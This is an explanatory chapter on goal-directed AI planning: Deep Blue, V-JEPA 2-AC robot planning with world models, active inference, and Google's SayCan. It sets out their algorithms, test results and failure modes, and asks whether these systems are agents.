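Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match, had all of these parts, and people built them largely by hand. Its world model was the rules of chess, which determine the exact position after any move. Its measure was an evaluation function, a formula that scored a position by combining thousands of its features, such as the pieces left and the safety of the king. Its search looked ahead through moves and replies, examining up to about 200 million positions a second.

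The search assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose one move lets the opponent reach a position that scores +3 or −5, and another lets the opponent reach one that scores +1 or 0. The program chooses the second move because its worst result is 0, even though the first could lead to +3. When Kasparov blocked a plan, the program searched again from the new position for another way to win. The same program would have played to lose if an engineer had reversed the sign of every score.

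Engineers can't write down rules for what a camera will show after a robot arm moves 5 cm to the left, so they train a network to predict it. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *World Models* that RL researchers often use "world model" narrowly, for a model that predicts both the next state and the reward. In the wider sense, a world model is any learned simulator of an environment. It doesn't have to predict reward, so the goal can be supplied separately.

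### How V-JEPA 2-AC plans

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) built a system of this wider kind at Meta, which they describe in *V-JEPA 2*. The system, V-JEPA 2-AC (AC stands for "action-conditioned"), steers a robot arm towards a goal shown in a photograph, and none of its parts learned from reward.

Training starts with more than a million hours of internet video. The training algorithm hides patches of each clip. An encoder, a network of up to a billion parameters, turns the visible patches into lists of numbers called a representation, and a second network predicts the representation of the hidden patches. Because the second network predicts a representation instead of pixels, the model can learn the path of a moving object without predicting the position of every leaf on a tree.

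*Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) describes a trivial solution to this kind of training, in which the encoder gives every image the same representation and the prediction error is zero. Such a model would be useless for planning, because every plan would appear to reach the goal. To prevent this, V-JEPA 2 takes its targets from a second copy of the encoder. No training signal passes through this copy, and its weights are a running average of the first copy's.

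The model can now fill in missing parts of a video, but it has no input for actions. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with about 300 million parameters, on under 62 hours of video from Droid, a public dataset in which people steered a robot arm by remote control. At each step $k$, the predictor receives the representation $z_k$ of the current frame and the state $s_k$ of the gripper (its position, its orientation and how far open it is). It also receives the action $a_k$, which is the change in that state before the next frame, a quarter of a second later. From these and the earlier frames in the clip it predicts the next representation, and its error is

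$$\|\hat z_{k+1} - z_{k+1}\|_1,$$

the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual numbers. A second error term covers predictions two steps ahead, for which the network uses its own first prediction as input. The recordings include failed attempts, and the training used no labels for task, success or reward. For a world model, a failed grasp is useful data about what happens when the gripper closes in the wrong place.

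To set a goal, someone supplies a photograph of the desired result, which the encoder turns into a representation $z_g$. For any candidate sequence of $T$ actions, the program computes

$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T};\, z_k, s_k, z_g) = \|P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g\|_1,$$

where $P$ is the representation that the predictor expects after the last action. The paper calls this an energy function. The lower the energy, the more closely the predicted result matches the photograph.

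The program uses the cross-entropy method to find low-energy actions. It draws random candidates from a bell curve centred on no movement, computes the energy of each, and keeps the few with the lowest energy. It then adjusts the centre and width of the curve to match those few and draws again. After several rounds, it uses the centre of the curve as the plan. The robot carries out only the first action, the camera takes a new picture, and the search begins again.

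Assran and colleagues plotted an example that shows why replanning helps. The correct movement was 10 cm to one side, but the energy was lowest at about 5 cm, so the model had the right direction but only about half the distance. The arm can still reach the goal if it moves 5 cm and the program searches again from there.

### Tests in two new laboratories

Without training the system further, Assran and colleagues tested it on arms in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid. When the photograph showed the gripper in a new place, the arm moved its gripper to within 4 cm of that place in all three cases they plotted. In harder tasks, the arm had to grasp a cup or a box, or pick it up and place it elsewhere.

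The team compared the system with Octo and Cosmos. Octo is a vision-language-action model, a network that outputs robot actions directly. The team fine-tuned it on all of Droid by behaviour cloning, with later frames of each recording as goals, so it is an example of asking a model for an outcome. Cosmos generates video. The team fine-tuned it on Droid to predict the results of actions and combined it with the same search method. All three systems ran in the second laboratory, with ten trials for each entry below.

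| | Octo | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp cup | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp box | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick and place cup | 10% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick and place box | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| Planning time per action | no search | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |

Averaged over both laboratories, V-JEPA 2-AC grasped the cup in 65% of trials and the box in 25%, compared with 15% and 0% for Octo. In pick-and-place, it averaged 80% for the cup and 65% for the box, compared with Octo's 15% and 10%. Eight successes in only ten trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 44% to 97%, so the results support the large differences but not the small ones. The comparison with Cosmos also partly reflects speed, because Cosmos was so slow that the team gave it 80 candidates per round instead of 800. Even then, a full pick-and-place attempt took more than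 an hour.

People also did part of the planning. For pick-and-place, they supplied photographs of the object in the gripper, of the object near its destination, and of the final result. The program worked toward the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4. In the timed comparison the search looked only one action ahead, so the photographs alone determined the order of the stages. The team also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well, because the model has to infer from the picture which way the arm will move, and the robot's base was often out of view.

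### Where the goal sits

The goal enters the system only as $z_g$ in the energy function. If someone replaces the photograph of a cup on the left with one of the cup on the right, the robot will work towards the new result without any change to its weights. To redirect the cloned warehouse cart, engineers would have needed an instruction input or new recordings. Without the search, V-JEPA 2-AC could still predict the result of any action, but it would have no way to choose one.

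This makes the goal easy to locate, but it may still be hard to specify. The distance depends on everything in the photograph, including the position of the arm, and not just on what the user cares about. It does not depend on anything outside the frame, so knocking over a glass there adds nothing to the energy. The search also treats two scenes as equally good if they differ only in ways that the encoder does not represent.

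The system passes the working test for goal-directedness when someone moves the cup, because the next search starts from the new scene. It would probably fail if someone reversed the motor wiring, because the frozen predictor would keep predicting the old effects. The arm would then move away from the goal, like the thermostat with the rewired heater.

### Longer tasks from a single photograph

Pick-and-place fails without the intermediate photographs. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) reports that V-JEPA 2-AC, given only the final image, had no successes in 50 trials with a cup or in 50 with a box. The arm has to move away from the destination to fetch the object, which can make the scene look less like the goal. Moving the empty gripper straight to the destination may already produce a fairly good match, so a search that selects for quick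 improvement gets stuck there.

Looking further ahead would help in principle, but prediction errors accumulate, because each predicted representation becomes the input for the next prediction. The number of possible plans also grows exponentially. With only five options per step, there are 25 two-step plans and almost 10 million ten-step plans.

Zhang and colleagues added a second world model that predicts further ahead. A network compresses each stretch of arm movements into four numbers, called a macro-action, and the second model predicts the scene at the end of the stretch. The program first searches for macro-actions that lead to the scene in the final photograph. It then uses the predicted representation after the first macro-action as the goal for an ordinary search over arm movements, so people don't have to photograph the intermediate goals. Both models learned only to predict the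 next representation, from about 130 hours of robot recordings.

With this addition, the arm succeeded in 70% of trials with the cup and 60% with the box. On drawer tasks, success rose from 30% to 70%. In a separate test on recorded data, the short-stride model predicted better up to one second ahead, but a single long stride was more accurate than a chain of short ones beyond a second and a half. The longer strides reduce the difficulty but don't remove it. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, success with two levels fell from 89% when the goal was 25 steps away to 61% when it was 75 steps away. With one level, it fell from 84% to 17%.

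*VJEPA* (2026) traces the general design to an earlier proposal by Yann LeCun, a member of the V-JEPA 2 team, for agents that predict at several time scales and plan without an explicit model of reward. The paper also describes work that reshapes the representation so that distances approximate a value function, which measures how well the system is likely to do from a given point. An empty gripper at the destination would then count as far from the goal, even if it looked similar. Like the Q-functions added to Decision Transformers, though, a value function is a tool from RL.

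In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) used larger models and far more data, with a single level of search. They trained predictors of 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 12 kinds of robot. Given one photograph of the desired final state, the largest succeeded in 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place attempts. They caution that these results can't be compared like for like with those of V-JEPA 2-AC, because their dataset was much larger. They trained the predictors without reward, but some of the data came from QT-Opt and MT-Opt, projects in which robots learned by RL.

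Using a larger model was not enough to make planning over longer horizons reliable. In a simulated task where the arm had to go around a kitchen appliance, smaller models often beat larger ones when training covered chains of only two predictions. After Zholus and colleagues extended the chains to ten predictions, performance improved fairly steadily with the amount of computing used in training, though models with fewer than 300 million parameters still tended to leave the arm stuck on the wrong side of the appliance. On the real robot, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object.

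The same team tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model that takes written instructions. It succeeded in 53% of pick-and-place attempts but in none of its attempts at lifting, although lifting is the simpler task. Zholus and colleagues suspect that verbs like "lift" are too rare in its fine-tuning data. A planner that compares images does not depend on how often a task appears under a particular name in the recordings.

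### When search finds the model's mistakes

The search can pick an action because it is good or because the model wrongly predicts that it is. Suppose that for one in every thousand possible actions, the model predicts complete success when the action would fail. A search that tries 10 random candidates will include such an action about 1% of the time, and a search that tries 800 will include one about 55% of the time. When this happens, that action gets the best rating. More search therefore helps only as long as the model is accurate about the actions the search finds.

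A cloned policy gets into unfamiliar situations through small accidental errors, whereas a search can select unfamiliar actions because the model overrates them. The search's candidates come from a random number generator, so Bayes' rule does not keep them near what demonstrators did, as it does for an outcome-conditioned model. The search can choose an action that no demonstrator ever took if its predicted result looks right. A planner can therefore find a good solution that is missing from the data, but it can also choose one that the designers would have ruled out had they thought of it.

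Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Viable World Models*, looked for such failures in V-JEPA 2-AC. They had it plan how a simulated arm should push a freestanding wall, then ran the chosen movements in a physics simulator. When the arm pushed high on the wall, the plan produced roughly the intended motion but did not reliably match the reference. When they gave the wall the properties of concrete, the plan did not reliably adapt. The search minimised a distance between representations that did not reflect whether the arm could exert enough force.

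Thorpe and colleagues show these failures as image sequences and give no success rates, so it is unclear how common they are. The concrete wall also tests something other than search, because a planner that has only a picture cannot tell apart two walls that look the same but differ in weight, however carefully it searches. Their main argument is that passive video often fits several physical systems that behave differently when pushed, and that more video of the same kind may not settle which one is present. They accept that deliberate experiments or direct measurements could. They would have a program build a suitable physical model for each question, but they call automatically selecting the model's parts the central open problem. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* tries the smaller change of training the representation to agree with measured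 physical states.

Engineers can also restrict the search. Assran and colleagues limited each movement to about 13 cm, because larger ones were rare in the training data and the model's predictions for them were less reliable. Zhang and colleagues based the bounds of their upper-level search on the range of macro-actions seen in training. Such limits rule out some novel solutions but make the predictions more likely to be right. Replanning also helps, but only with mistakes that are visible in the next picture and that the robot can still undo.

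### Language models as world models

The world model can also be a language model. A program describes the situation and the goal in words, lists several options, and asks the model what would happen after each. The program then chooses the option whose predicted result best meets the goal, either by asking the model or by computing a score, and carries it out. This is the outer loop in Paul Christiano's list of ways for a language model to become goal-directed. The goal is written in the prompt, so anyone who edits the prompt can change it.

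Text can describe situations for which there is no photograph, such as a customer's likely reaction to a letter. But the predictions have to be good enough to tell the options apart. Thorpe and colleagues tested this for simple physics with GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, using pictures of a ball about to roll down a ramp towards blocks, walls of jelly or a cup of water. With little context, the model sometimes predicted that the ball would miss the target. When the prompt stated that the ball would hit the cup, the model's predictions usually included the right effects but often left open whether the cup would tip over, though it did tip over in the simulation.

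It answered better when asked how a change would affect the outcome. It usually predicted correctly that a lower starting point would weaken the impact and that honey would slosh less than water. This could be enough for a planner that only has to choose the gentler of two pushes, but not for one that needs to know whether either push will spill the water. GPT-5.5 was probably also trained with RL, like most deployed language models.

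Using one model for every step also means that the same error can affect all of them. A model that wrongly treats a shop as open on Sundays may propose going there, predict a successful purchase and rate the plan highly. The rating is not an independent check, because it relies on the same false assumption. Generating more options will not fix this unless some of the predictions are based on another source, such as the shop's website.

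### Preferred observations instead of reward

Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed to explain perception and action in living things, describes planning without the word "reward". The agent has a model of what it will observe after each possible plan, and also a probability distribution $\tilde p(o)$ that gives high probability to the observations $o$ it prefers. An animal's preferred observations might include a normal body temperature. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy, which one can write as

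$$G = -\mathbb{E}[\ln \tilde p(o)] - \mathbb{E}[\text{information gain}].$$

Both averages are over the observations that the model predicts for the plan. The first term is low when the agent expects to observe what it prefers. The second term lowers $G$ for plans that would reduce the agent's uncertainty about the world.

Researchers disagree about whether this differs from maximising reward in more than notation. We can turn any reward function $r(o)$ into a preference by setting $\tilde p(o)$ proportional to $e^{r(o)}$. Then $\ln \tilde p(o)$ equals $r(o)$ minus a constant, so the first term ranks plans exactly as expected reward does. The energy function of V-JEPA 2-AC fits the same scheme, because if $\tilde p(z)$ is proportional to $e^{-\|z - z_g\|_1}$, the first term is the distance to the goal plus a constant.

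Defenders of active inference value the second term of $G$ because it can lead an agent to act first to gain information, for example by moving the arm slightly to see how the camera is oriented. V-JEPA 2-AC has no term that would favour such a movement. Defenders also like that curiosity and preference come from one quantity, in the same units. Critics reply that designers of reward-based systems can add a bonus for information, and often do. Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley have also argued that the information term does not follow from minimising free energy, because the most direct extension of free energy to future observations discourages exploration.

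The algebra supports the critics' claim about the first term. The second term does change behaviour, but either vocabulary can express it. Neither version needs RL, since a designer can write down $\tilde p(o)$ or $r(o)$ by hand.

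## SayCan: a language model chooses, a robot acts

A planner that compares images needs a photograph of the desired result, which someone who says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" doesn't have. A language model is better suited to this request because its training text contains many descriptions of how people clean things up. In SayCan, researchers at Google used a language model to choose what a robot should do next in an office kitchen.

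### Advice the robot cannot follow

A language model that writes freely tends to produce advice for a person. *Towards Helpful Robots* (Ichter and Hausman, 2022) gives two models' replies to the spill request. The reply from OpenAI's GPT-3 was a suggestion to try a vacuum cleaner. The reply from FLAN, a Google model fine-tuned to follow instructions, was an apology for spilling the drink. Both are plausible in a conversation, but neither named an action the robot could take, since it had no vacuum cleaner and could act only with its wheels, one arm and a two-fingered gripper.

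*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), which introduced SayCan, attributes such replies to missing information. The language model has no list of what the robot can do. It also has no view of the room, so even with the list it might propose picking up a sponge that is on the other side of the kitchen. Example plans in the prompt help with the format, but the researchers found that the model still sometimes wrote steps the robot could not carry out.

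SayCan therefore does not let the language model write its own steps. The robot has a fixed set of skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the sponge", and the language model only rates these descriptions as possible next lines of a plan. Any language model can do this. For a description made of the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_m$, the program multiplies the model's probabilities for the tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

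$$p(\ell) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p(w_j \mid \text{prompt}, w_1, \dots, w_{j-1}).$$

The rating therefore depends on wording as well as meaning. Ahn and colleagues found that misspelled skill names, or "a" in place of "an", could cause problems. Misspellings in users' requests were less risky because the program never rates the requests.

### The algorithm and its assumptions

SayCan repeats the same few operations until the plan ends.

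1. The program places the user's instruction in a prompt, after a set of example requests and plans, and adds the opening of a numbered plan.
2. The language model gives a probability to each skill's description as the next step.
3. An affordance function gives each skill an affordance score, the estimated probability that it will succeed from the robot's present state.
4. The program multiplies the two numbers for each skill, and a controller carries out the skill with the highest product.
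5. The program adds that skill's description to the plan in the prompt and goes back to the second operation. It stops when "done", which is also on the list, has the highest product.

Let $i$ be the instruction, $s_n$ the state of the robot and kitchen at step $n$, and $\ell_\pi$ the description of skill $\pi$. Let $c_\pi$ be the event that the skill succeeds. The program chooses

$$\pi_n = \arg\max_{\pi}\; p(c_\pi \mid s_n, \ell_\pi)\; p(\ell_\pi \mid i, \ell_{\pi_0}, \dots, \ell_{\pi_{n-1}}),$$

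where $\arg\max$ means the skill for which the product is largest.

The product is meant to be proportional to the probability that the skill will make progress on the instruction. Ahn and colleagues assume that a skill makes no progress if it fails, and that if it succeeds, it makes progress with the probability the language model gave its description. The probability of progress is then the probability of success times the language model's probability.

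A failed skill can do worse than make no progress, for example if the gripper knocks over a glass. The formula has no term for harm, so two skills that are equally likely to work get the same score, even if one fails safely and the other breaks something when it fails.

A language model's probability for a piece of text is also not quite the probability that the step it describes is right. If a user asks for a drink and any of four sodas would do, the probability is split among them, and each might get 0.15. A bottle of water that suits the user less could get 0.25 and be rated highest. The language model also gives the same ratings whatever the camera shows, although the right step can depend on the scene. For example, a can of cola on the table may be the replacement the user wants or the one that has just spilled.

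Multiplying the scores can also favour a feasible skill over a relevant one. If the right skill has a language score of 0.6 and an affordance score of 0.1, the product is 0.06. An irrelevant skill with scores of 0.08 and 0.95 gets 0.076, so the robot would carry that one out.

SayCan also differs from the planners that search through a world model. It chooses one skill at a time without comparing whole plans, and none of its components outputs a prediction of how a skill will change the kitchen. The skills still come in a sensible order because the example plans and much of the language model's training text put finding an object before picking it up.

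The examples in the prompt improve the model's plans considerably. Ahn and colleagues tried different numbers of them on 50 instructions in a text-only simulator. With no examples, the model got about half of the plans right when it didn't have to stop at the right point, but only 10% when the plan also had to end with "done". One example raised the second figure to 64%, four raised it to 82%, and the 17 in the final prompt raised it to 88%. The language model already had much of the information about how to clean or fetch things, but it relied mostly on the prompt for how to end a plan.

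### Two steps of a spill

Suppose the user says, "I spilled my coke, can you bring me something to clean it up?" The robot is next to the user and no sponge is in view. The numbers below are invented, except for the affordance score of 0.1 for "done", which Ahn and colleagues used throughout. The list is much shorter than a real one, so the language scores do not add up to 1.

| Skill | Step 1: language | Step 1: affordance | Step 1: product | Step 2: language | Step 2: affordance | Step 2: product |
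|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.80 | 0.90 | **0.720** |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.95 | **0.285** | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Bring it to you | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.076 |
| Find a coke can | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.019 |
| Done | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

At the first step, the language model rates "pick up the sponge" highest, which is reasonable given that it cannot see the room. But the robot has almost no chance of grasping a sponge that isn't there, so the product of the two scores is small and SayCan chooses "find a sponge" instead. "Bring it to you" gets an affordance score of zero because the robot is already beside the user, and SayCan blocks skills whose result has already been achieved.

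The robot drives to the sponge, and the program adds "find a sponge" to the plan. The language model now assigns a higher probability to picking up the sponge, since that usually follows finding it, and the affordance score rises because the camera now shows a sponge within reach. The robot picks it up. In the following rounds, "bring it to you" scores highest, and then "done".

Ahn and colleagues show a real case of this kind on the project's website. The language model rated picking up the sponge highest, but the affordance scores led the system to choose "find a sponge" instead. The robot then drove to a stored position rather than looking around for the sponge, because the team assumed that the positions of objects were known.

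The low score for "done" makes it hard for the robot to stop while it can still do something useful. The robot chooses "done" over a skill with an affordance score of 0.9 only if the language model gives "done" more than nine times that skill's probability. In one test with two sodas, this kept the robot going after it had delivered only the first can.

### The kitchen tests

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan with PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, on 101 instructions involving 15 objects and five places. They ran the tests in a real office kitchen and in a mock copy of it, where the robot's skills had been trained. Three people rated each trial. A plan counted as correct if at least two raters agreed that the chosen skills could achieve the instruction, even if the robot then dropped something. An execution counted as a success if at least two agreed, after watching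 the robot, that it had done the task.

The table gives the results in the mock kitchen. The last column is for a version that ignored the affordance scores and always chose the skill with the highest language score.

| Kind of instruction | Number | Correct plans | Executed | Correct plans without affordance scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single skill ("let go of the coke can") | 15 | 100% | 100% | 73% |
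| Indirect nouns ("bring me a fruit") | 15 | 67% | 47% | 53% |
| Indirect verbs ("restock the rice chips on the far counter") | 15 | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Steps spelled out | 15 | 93% | 87% | 93% |
| Different starting situations | 11 | 64% | 55% | 18% |
| Requests collected from the public and kitchen users | 15 | 87% | 87% | 67% |
| Long tasks | 15 | 73% | 47% | 67% |
| All | 101 | 84% | 74% | 67% |

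In the real kitchen, 81% of plans were correct and the robot carried out 60% of the instructions. SayCan therefore still chose skills well in a new place, and most of the drop in performance came from the robot's movements. When the user spelled out the steps, for instance, plans were correct 93% of the time in both kitchens, but successful executions fell from 87% to 47% in the real one.

Execution failures also lowered the success rate more on long tasks than on short ones, as we would expect if every skill has some chance of failing. For example, a robot that completes each skill 95% of the time will complete eight in a row only about 66% of the time. Most of the incorrect plans for long tasks ended too soon, typically after the robot had brought one of two objects.

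Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of the planning errors to the language model and 35% to the affordance scores. The language model often failed with negation, as in "bring me a snack that isn't an apple", and with indirect descriptions, such as drinks with caffeine. The team got better results when the model first wrote a sentence of explanation, which the program added to the prompt before rating the skills. For a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, the model named lime soda in its explanation, and the ratings then matched that choice. The team shows a few successes with this method but gives no success rate.

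SayCan was tested under favourable conditions. The team had defined 551 skills but used only those that worked best and combined most easily, and it left opening drawers out of the main tests because the robot was too unreliable at it. These choices affected every version, so the comparison between versions is more informative than the 84% figure.

### Where reward entered

The language model PaLM learned by predicting text, and FLAN, also a language model, had supervised training on instructions and answers. Neither received a reward for anything a robot did. To pick up objects, the robot used a policy trained by behaviour cloning on 68,000 demonstrations, which people gave over 11 months by remotely controlling 10 robots.

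Reward entered through the affordance scores for "pick up" skills. In a simulator, Ahn and colleagues trained a Q-function by RL, with a reward of 1 if the robot completed the skill and 0 if it did not. With only these two possible rewards, and no discount for reward that comes later, the future reward it estimates is

$$1 \times p(\text{success}) + 0 \times p(\text{failure}) = p(\text{success}).$$

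To score a skill, the program searches for the arm movement with the highest Q-value, using the same cross-entropy method as V-JEPA 2-AC. The raw values did not match actual probabilities, so the team set values up to 0.2 to 0, set values of 0.5 or more to 1, and scaled the values in between linearly from 0 to 1.

The score estimates how well the RL policy would do, but the cloned policy moves the arm, because the clones had higher success rates. This difference probably matters little for telling whether a sponge is within reach, but it matters more for an object that only one of the policies can grasp.

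The other skills in the main tests used neither cloning nor RL. For "go to" and "find", a conventional route planner drove the robot, and the affordance score depended on distance. The printed formula gives 1 at every distance, which looks like a misprint. If the score was meant to fall from 1 nearby to 0 at 100 metres, it would still be close to 1 everywhere in a kitchen. For "put down", an engineer's script lowered the arm until it touched a surface. The score was always 1, because the language model rarely proposed putting something down before picking it up.

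Some of the cloned policy's training data was also selected by reward. Robots running earlier policies recorded 276,000 attempts, and the team kept 12,000 successful ones and added them to the demonstrations. About 15% of the training examples were therefore included because the robot's own actions had worked. The training was still supervised, but repeating this selection and training many times would amount to RL, as with repeated outcome conditioning.

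SayCan's reinforcement learning rewarded the robot only for single skills, such as picking up a sponge. Nothing in the training depended on whether a sequence of skills achieved what a user had asked, such as cleaning up a spill.

Google released a version of SayCan for anyone to run that uses no RL for its affordance scores or its controller. Its language model is GPT-3, and its robot arm moves coloured blocks around a simulated table, for example into bowls. In an online copy of the program, *use knowledge and ground truth to improve reliability of LMM generated contents*, an object detector is run on one picture of the table. A skill such as moving the blue block to the red bowl gets an affordance score of 1 if the detector found both objects and 0 if it did not. The controller was trained by supervised learning on about 10,000 moves generated by a script. The simulator's reward function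 always returns zero, with a note to write a proper check later.

The copy describes its language model as InstructGPT, a name OpenAI also used for models trained with RL from human feedback, so it does not prove on its own that the whole system can work without RL. The language model does not need RL, though, because PaLM did the same job in the kitchen after being trained only to predict text. SayCan co-author Fei Xia wrote in a post quoted by InfoQ (2022) that a new skill needs only a policy, a description and an affordance function. Engineers could get a learned affordance score without RL by recording many attempts at a skill, labelling each as a success or failure, and training a network to predict the label from the first camera image.

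### What each part contributes

If RL doesn't make SayCan goal-directed, the behaviour must come from how its parts work together. The team ran experiments with some of these parts removed, so we can see what SayCan loses without them.

Without the language model, the robot failed most tasks. It could still pick up a sponge, but it had no way to work out that a spilled drink called for one. When Ahn and colleagues gave the full instruction directly to the cloned policy, it completed none of the 101 tasks. In another version, a program compared the instruction with the known commands and sequences of commands, and gave the policy the one closest in meaning. This version completed 60% of the single-skill instructions and none of the others, or 9% overall.

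The quality of the language model also mattered. With FLAN instead of PaLM, the system produced correct plans for 70% of the instructions and carried out 61%. Ahn and colleagues also compared sizes of PaLM in a version where the model wrote its own steps and a program matched each one to the most similar skill. The share of correct plans was 38% with 8 billion parameters, 72% with 62 billion and 74% with 540 billion. These models didn't differ in robot experience, so the improvement came from better text prediction. On these tasks, the improvement had nearly levelled off by 62 billion parameters.

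Removing the affordance scores reduced planning accuracy less overall. PaLM still planned 67% of the instructions correctly, and 74% when it wrote its own steps. The scores helped FLAN, a weaker language model, more. Ichter and Hausman report that adding them raised its accuracy from 38% to 70%. A good language model can often predict which steps will be possible, because in most kitchens the robot has to go to an object before it can pick it up. Affordance scores become essential when that prediction is wrong for the kitchen the robot is in at that moment.

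The instruction sets the robot's goal. In an example on the project's website, a user who had spilled a coke asked for something to clean it up, and the robot set off for a sponge. When the user asked for a replacement instead, it went to find a coke can. The model's weights, the robot's skills and the affordance functions were the same for both requests. The system also handled instructions in other languages, because PaLM was trained on multilingual text. The team tested three requests in English, Chinese, French and Spanish, and 11 of the 12 versions led to a correct plan.

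Without the robot's body to act on the chosen text, SayCan would only output a recipe for a person to read. The pick policy chooses each small movement from a new camera image, so if the sponge slides a few centimetres as the gripper approaches, the policy can correct for it. Together with the arm, the policy is already a small goal-directed system. Its goal is to have a named object in the gripper, though it can only cope with small disturbances. This qualifies the claim that SayCan is an agent though none of its parts is one, but the language model and the affordance functions still change nothing in the kitchen by themselves.

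Each round updates the plan in the prompt and the affordance scores, so the system can build a sequence even though each rating covers only one skill. Ahn and colleagues ran no version without this loop, but the tabletop program keeps only the prompt updates. It computes the affordance scores once, from the first picture, and chooses the entire plan before the arm moves. If a block rolls off the table during the second move, the remaining moves stay the same. The program adapts to where things are at the start, but after that it can adjust only through whatever the controller can correct within a move.

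SayCan combines two items from Paul Christiano's list, imitation and an outer loop. The language model continues a plan in the style of the helpful robot in its prompt, and the loop carries out one line at a time. This loop is simpler than the one Christiano described because it selects a step by the chance that the step will work, without predicting what would happen afterward.

### Blocked routes in the kitchen

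Giving the robot the same instruction in different starting situations comes close to the working test of blocking a system's usual route. The team asked the robot to put a coke can on the far counter, starting beside the user, at the table, at the table with the can already in its gripper, or at the far counter with the can in its gripper. When it starts beside the user, it has to find the can, pick it up, go to the counter and put it down, whereas when it starts at the counter with the can, it only has to put it down.

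The language model receives the same text in all these cases, so without affordance scores it must produce the same plan every time. Adding the scores raised the share of correct plans in this group from 18% to 64%. With only 11 instructions in the group, that is a change from two correct plans to seven, but it is the largest gain in the table and is what we would expect from the algorithm. SayCan passes this part of the test, though unreliably, and most of the remaining failures came from affordance scores that were wrong for the situation.

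SayCan does much worse when a skill fails halfway through a plan. Suppose the robot tries to pick up the sponge and misses. The program still adds "pick up the sponge" to the plan, because the prompt records only which skills it has started, not their results. The language model then continues a plan in which the robot appears to be holding a sponge. It might give "bring it to you" a probability of 0.85 and "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.02. With affordance scores of 0.95 and 0.90, the products are about 0.81 and 0.02, so the robot drives to the user with nothing in its gripper. "Put down the sponge" will then score well too, since its affordance score is always 1.

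SayCan has some of the information it needs to correct the mistake, because the sponge is still on the counter and the affordance score for picking it up stays high. But that score measures only whether the skill would work now, and a low language score can outweigh it. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot easily react when a skill fails despite a high score. A follow-up system, Inner Monologue, adds reports of success or failure to the prompt.

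This is the same kind of error that Ortega and colleagues describe in models that copy experts. In every example plan in SayCan's prompt, all the steps work, so the language model continues its own plan as if each earlier step had worked too.

A later test with drawers shows the problems this can cause. The team added skills for opening and closing a drawer and for moving things in and out of it. A handwritten affordance rule treated all of these skills as possible whenever the robot stood next to the drawer, whether or not the drawer was open. In 21 trials every plan was correct, but only 33% of executions succeeded. The robot often failed to open the drawer wide enough or to close it fully, and because this didn't change the scores, the next skill was still rated as feasible. The robot never succeeded when the instruction was to restock both a coke and a pepsi.

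SayCan also fails the stricter test of Kenton and colleagues, which is whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Suppose an engineer swapped the controllers for two skills, so that "pick up the sponge" made the robot pick up an apple. The language model would rate the words as before, and the frozen affordance function would still give "pick up the sponge" a high score whenever a sponge was in reach. The robot would therefore keep picking up apples when people asked for help with a spilled drink. As with the thermostat, the system meets the definition of an agent only if it includes the engineers, who would notice and fix the labels.

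### Whose goal it is

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, argues that much confusion about language models comes from mixing up the model with the system around it. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he says that a bare language model only models which words are likely to follow others. It has no access to the world to check a sentence against, so he thinks it is a mistake even to ask whether it has beliefs in the full sense. He thinks the question does make sense for a whole system, but his answer for a simple chatbot is still no.

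Shanahan discusses SayCan as a harder case. He allows that one could argue its skill descriptions have meaning for the robot in a way that a chatbot's sentences do not, because they connect perception with action. But he points out that the language model learned from text alone, without joint activity with other speakers, and that the robot uses language for very little. If a robot says it can fetch a cup and then does so, a user might reasonably say it knew the cup was there. He thinks a careful engineer would hesitate to say that it understood the situation, especially if it can perform only a few simple actions in a controlled environment.

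His argument is about belief and understanding, so it does not settle whether SayCan has a goal. The distinction between the part and the whole still applies easily. PaLM's output is the same whether the robot fetches the sponge or has been unplugged, so it is the larger system that pursues a clean table. His caution applies less well, because whether a system understands a kitchen may depend on much more than its behaviour, whereas the working test for goal-directedness is only whether its actions adapt so that the outcome still comes about.

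Some writers treat the language model itself as the agent. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025), which discusses SayCan under robot planning, describes an "LLM agent" that has to understand the robot's skills and surroundings. In SayCan, though, the language model never receives the affordance scores, which contain most of the information about the surroundings. Calling it the agent would credit it with adaptations it cannot make, such as going to find a sponge because none is in view.

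Someone could accept that the whole system adapts and still object that it has no goal of its own. On this view, the user is the agent, and uses SayCan as a tool to get the spill cleaned up. SayCan starts when someone gives an instruction, stops when it selects "done", and pursues nothing between instructions.

We can call a goal borrowed if it comes from outside the system for each task and ends with that task, and the system's own if it persists across tasks and affects what the system does regardless of what anyone asks. SayCan's goals are clearly borrowed, as the objection says, but SayCan could still be an agent, because where a goal comes from is separate from how flexibly a system pursues it. A courier who delivers a parcel for a stranger also has a borrowed goal, and still has to find a way around a closed road.

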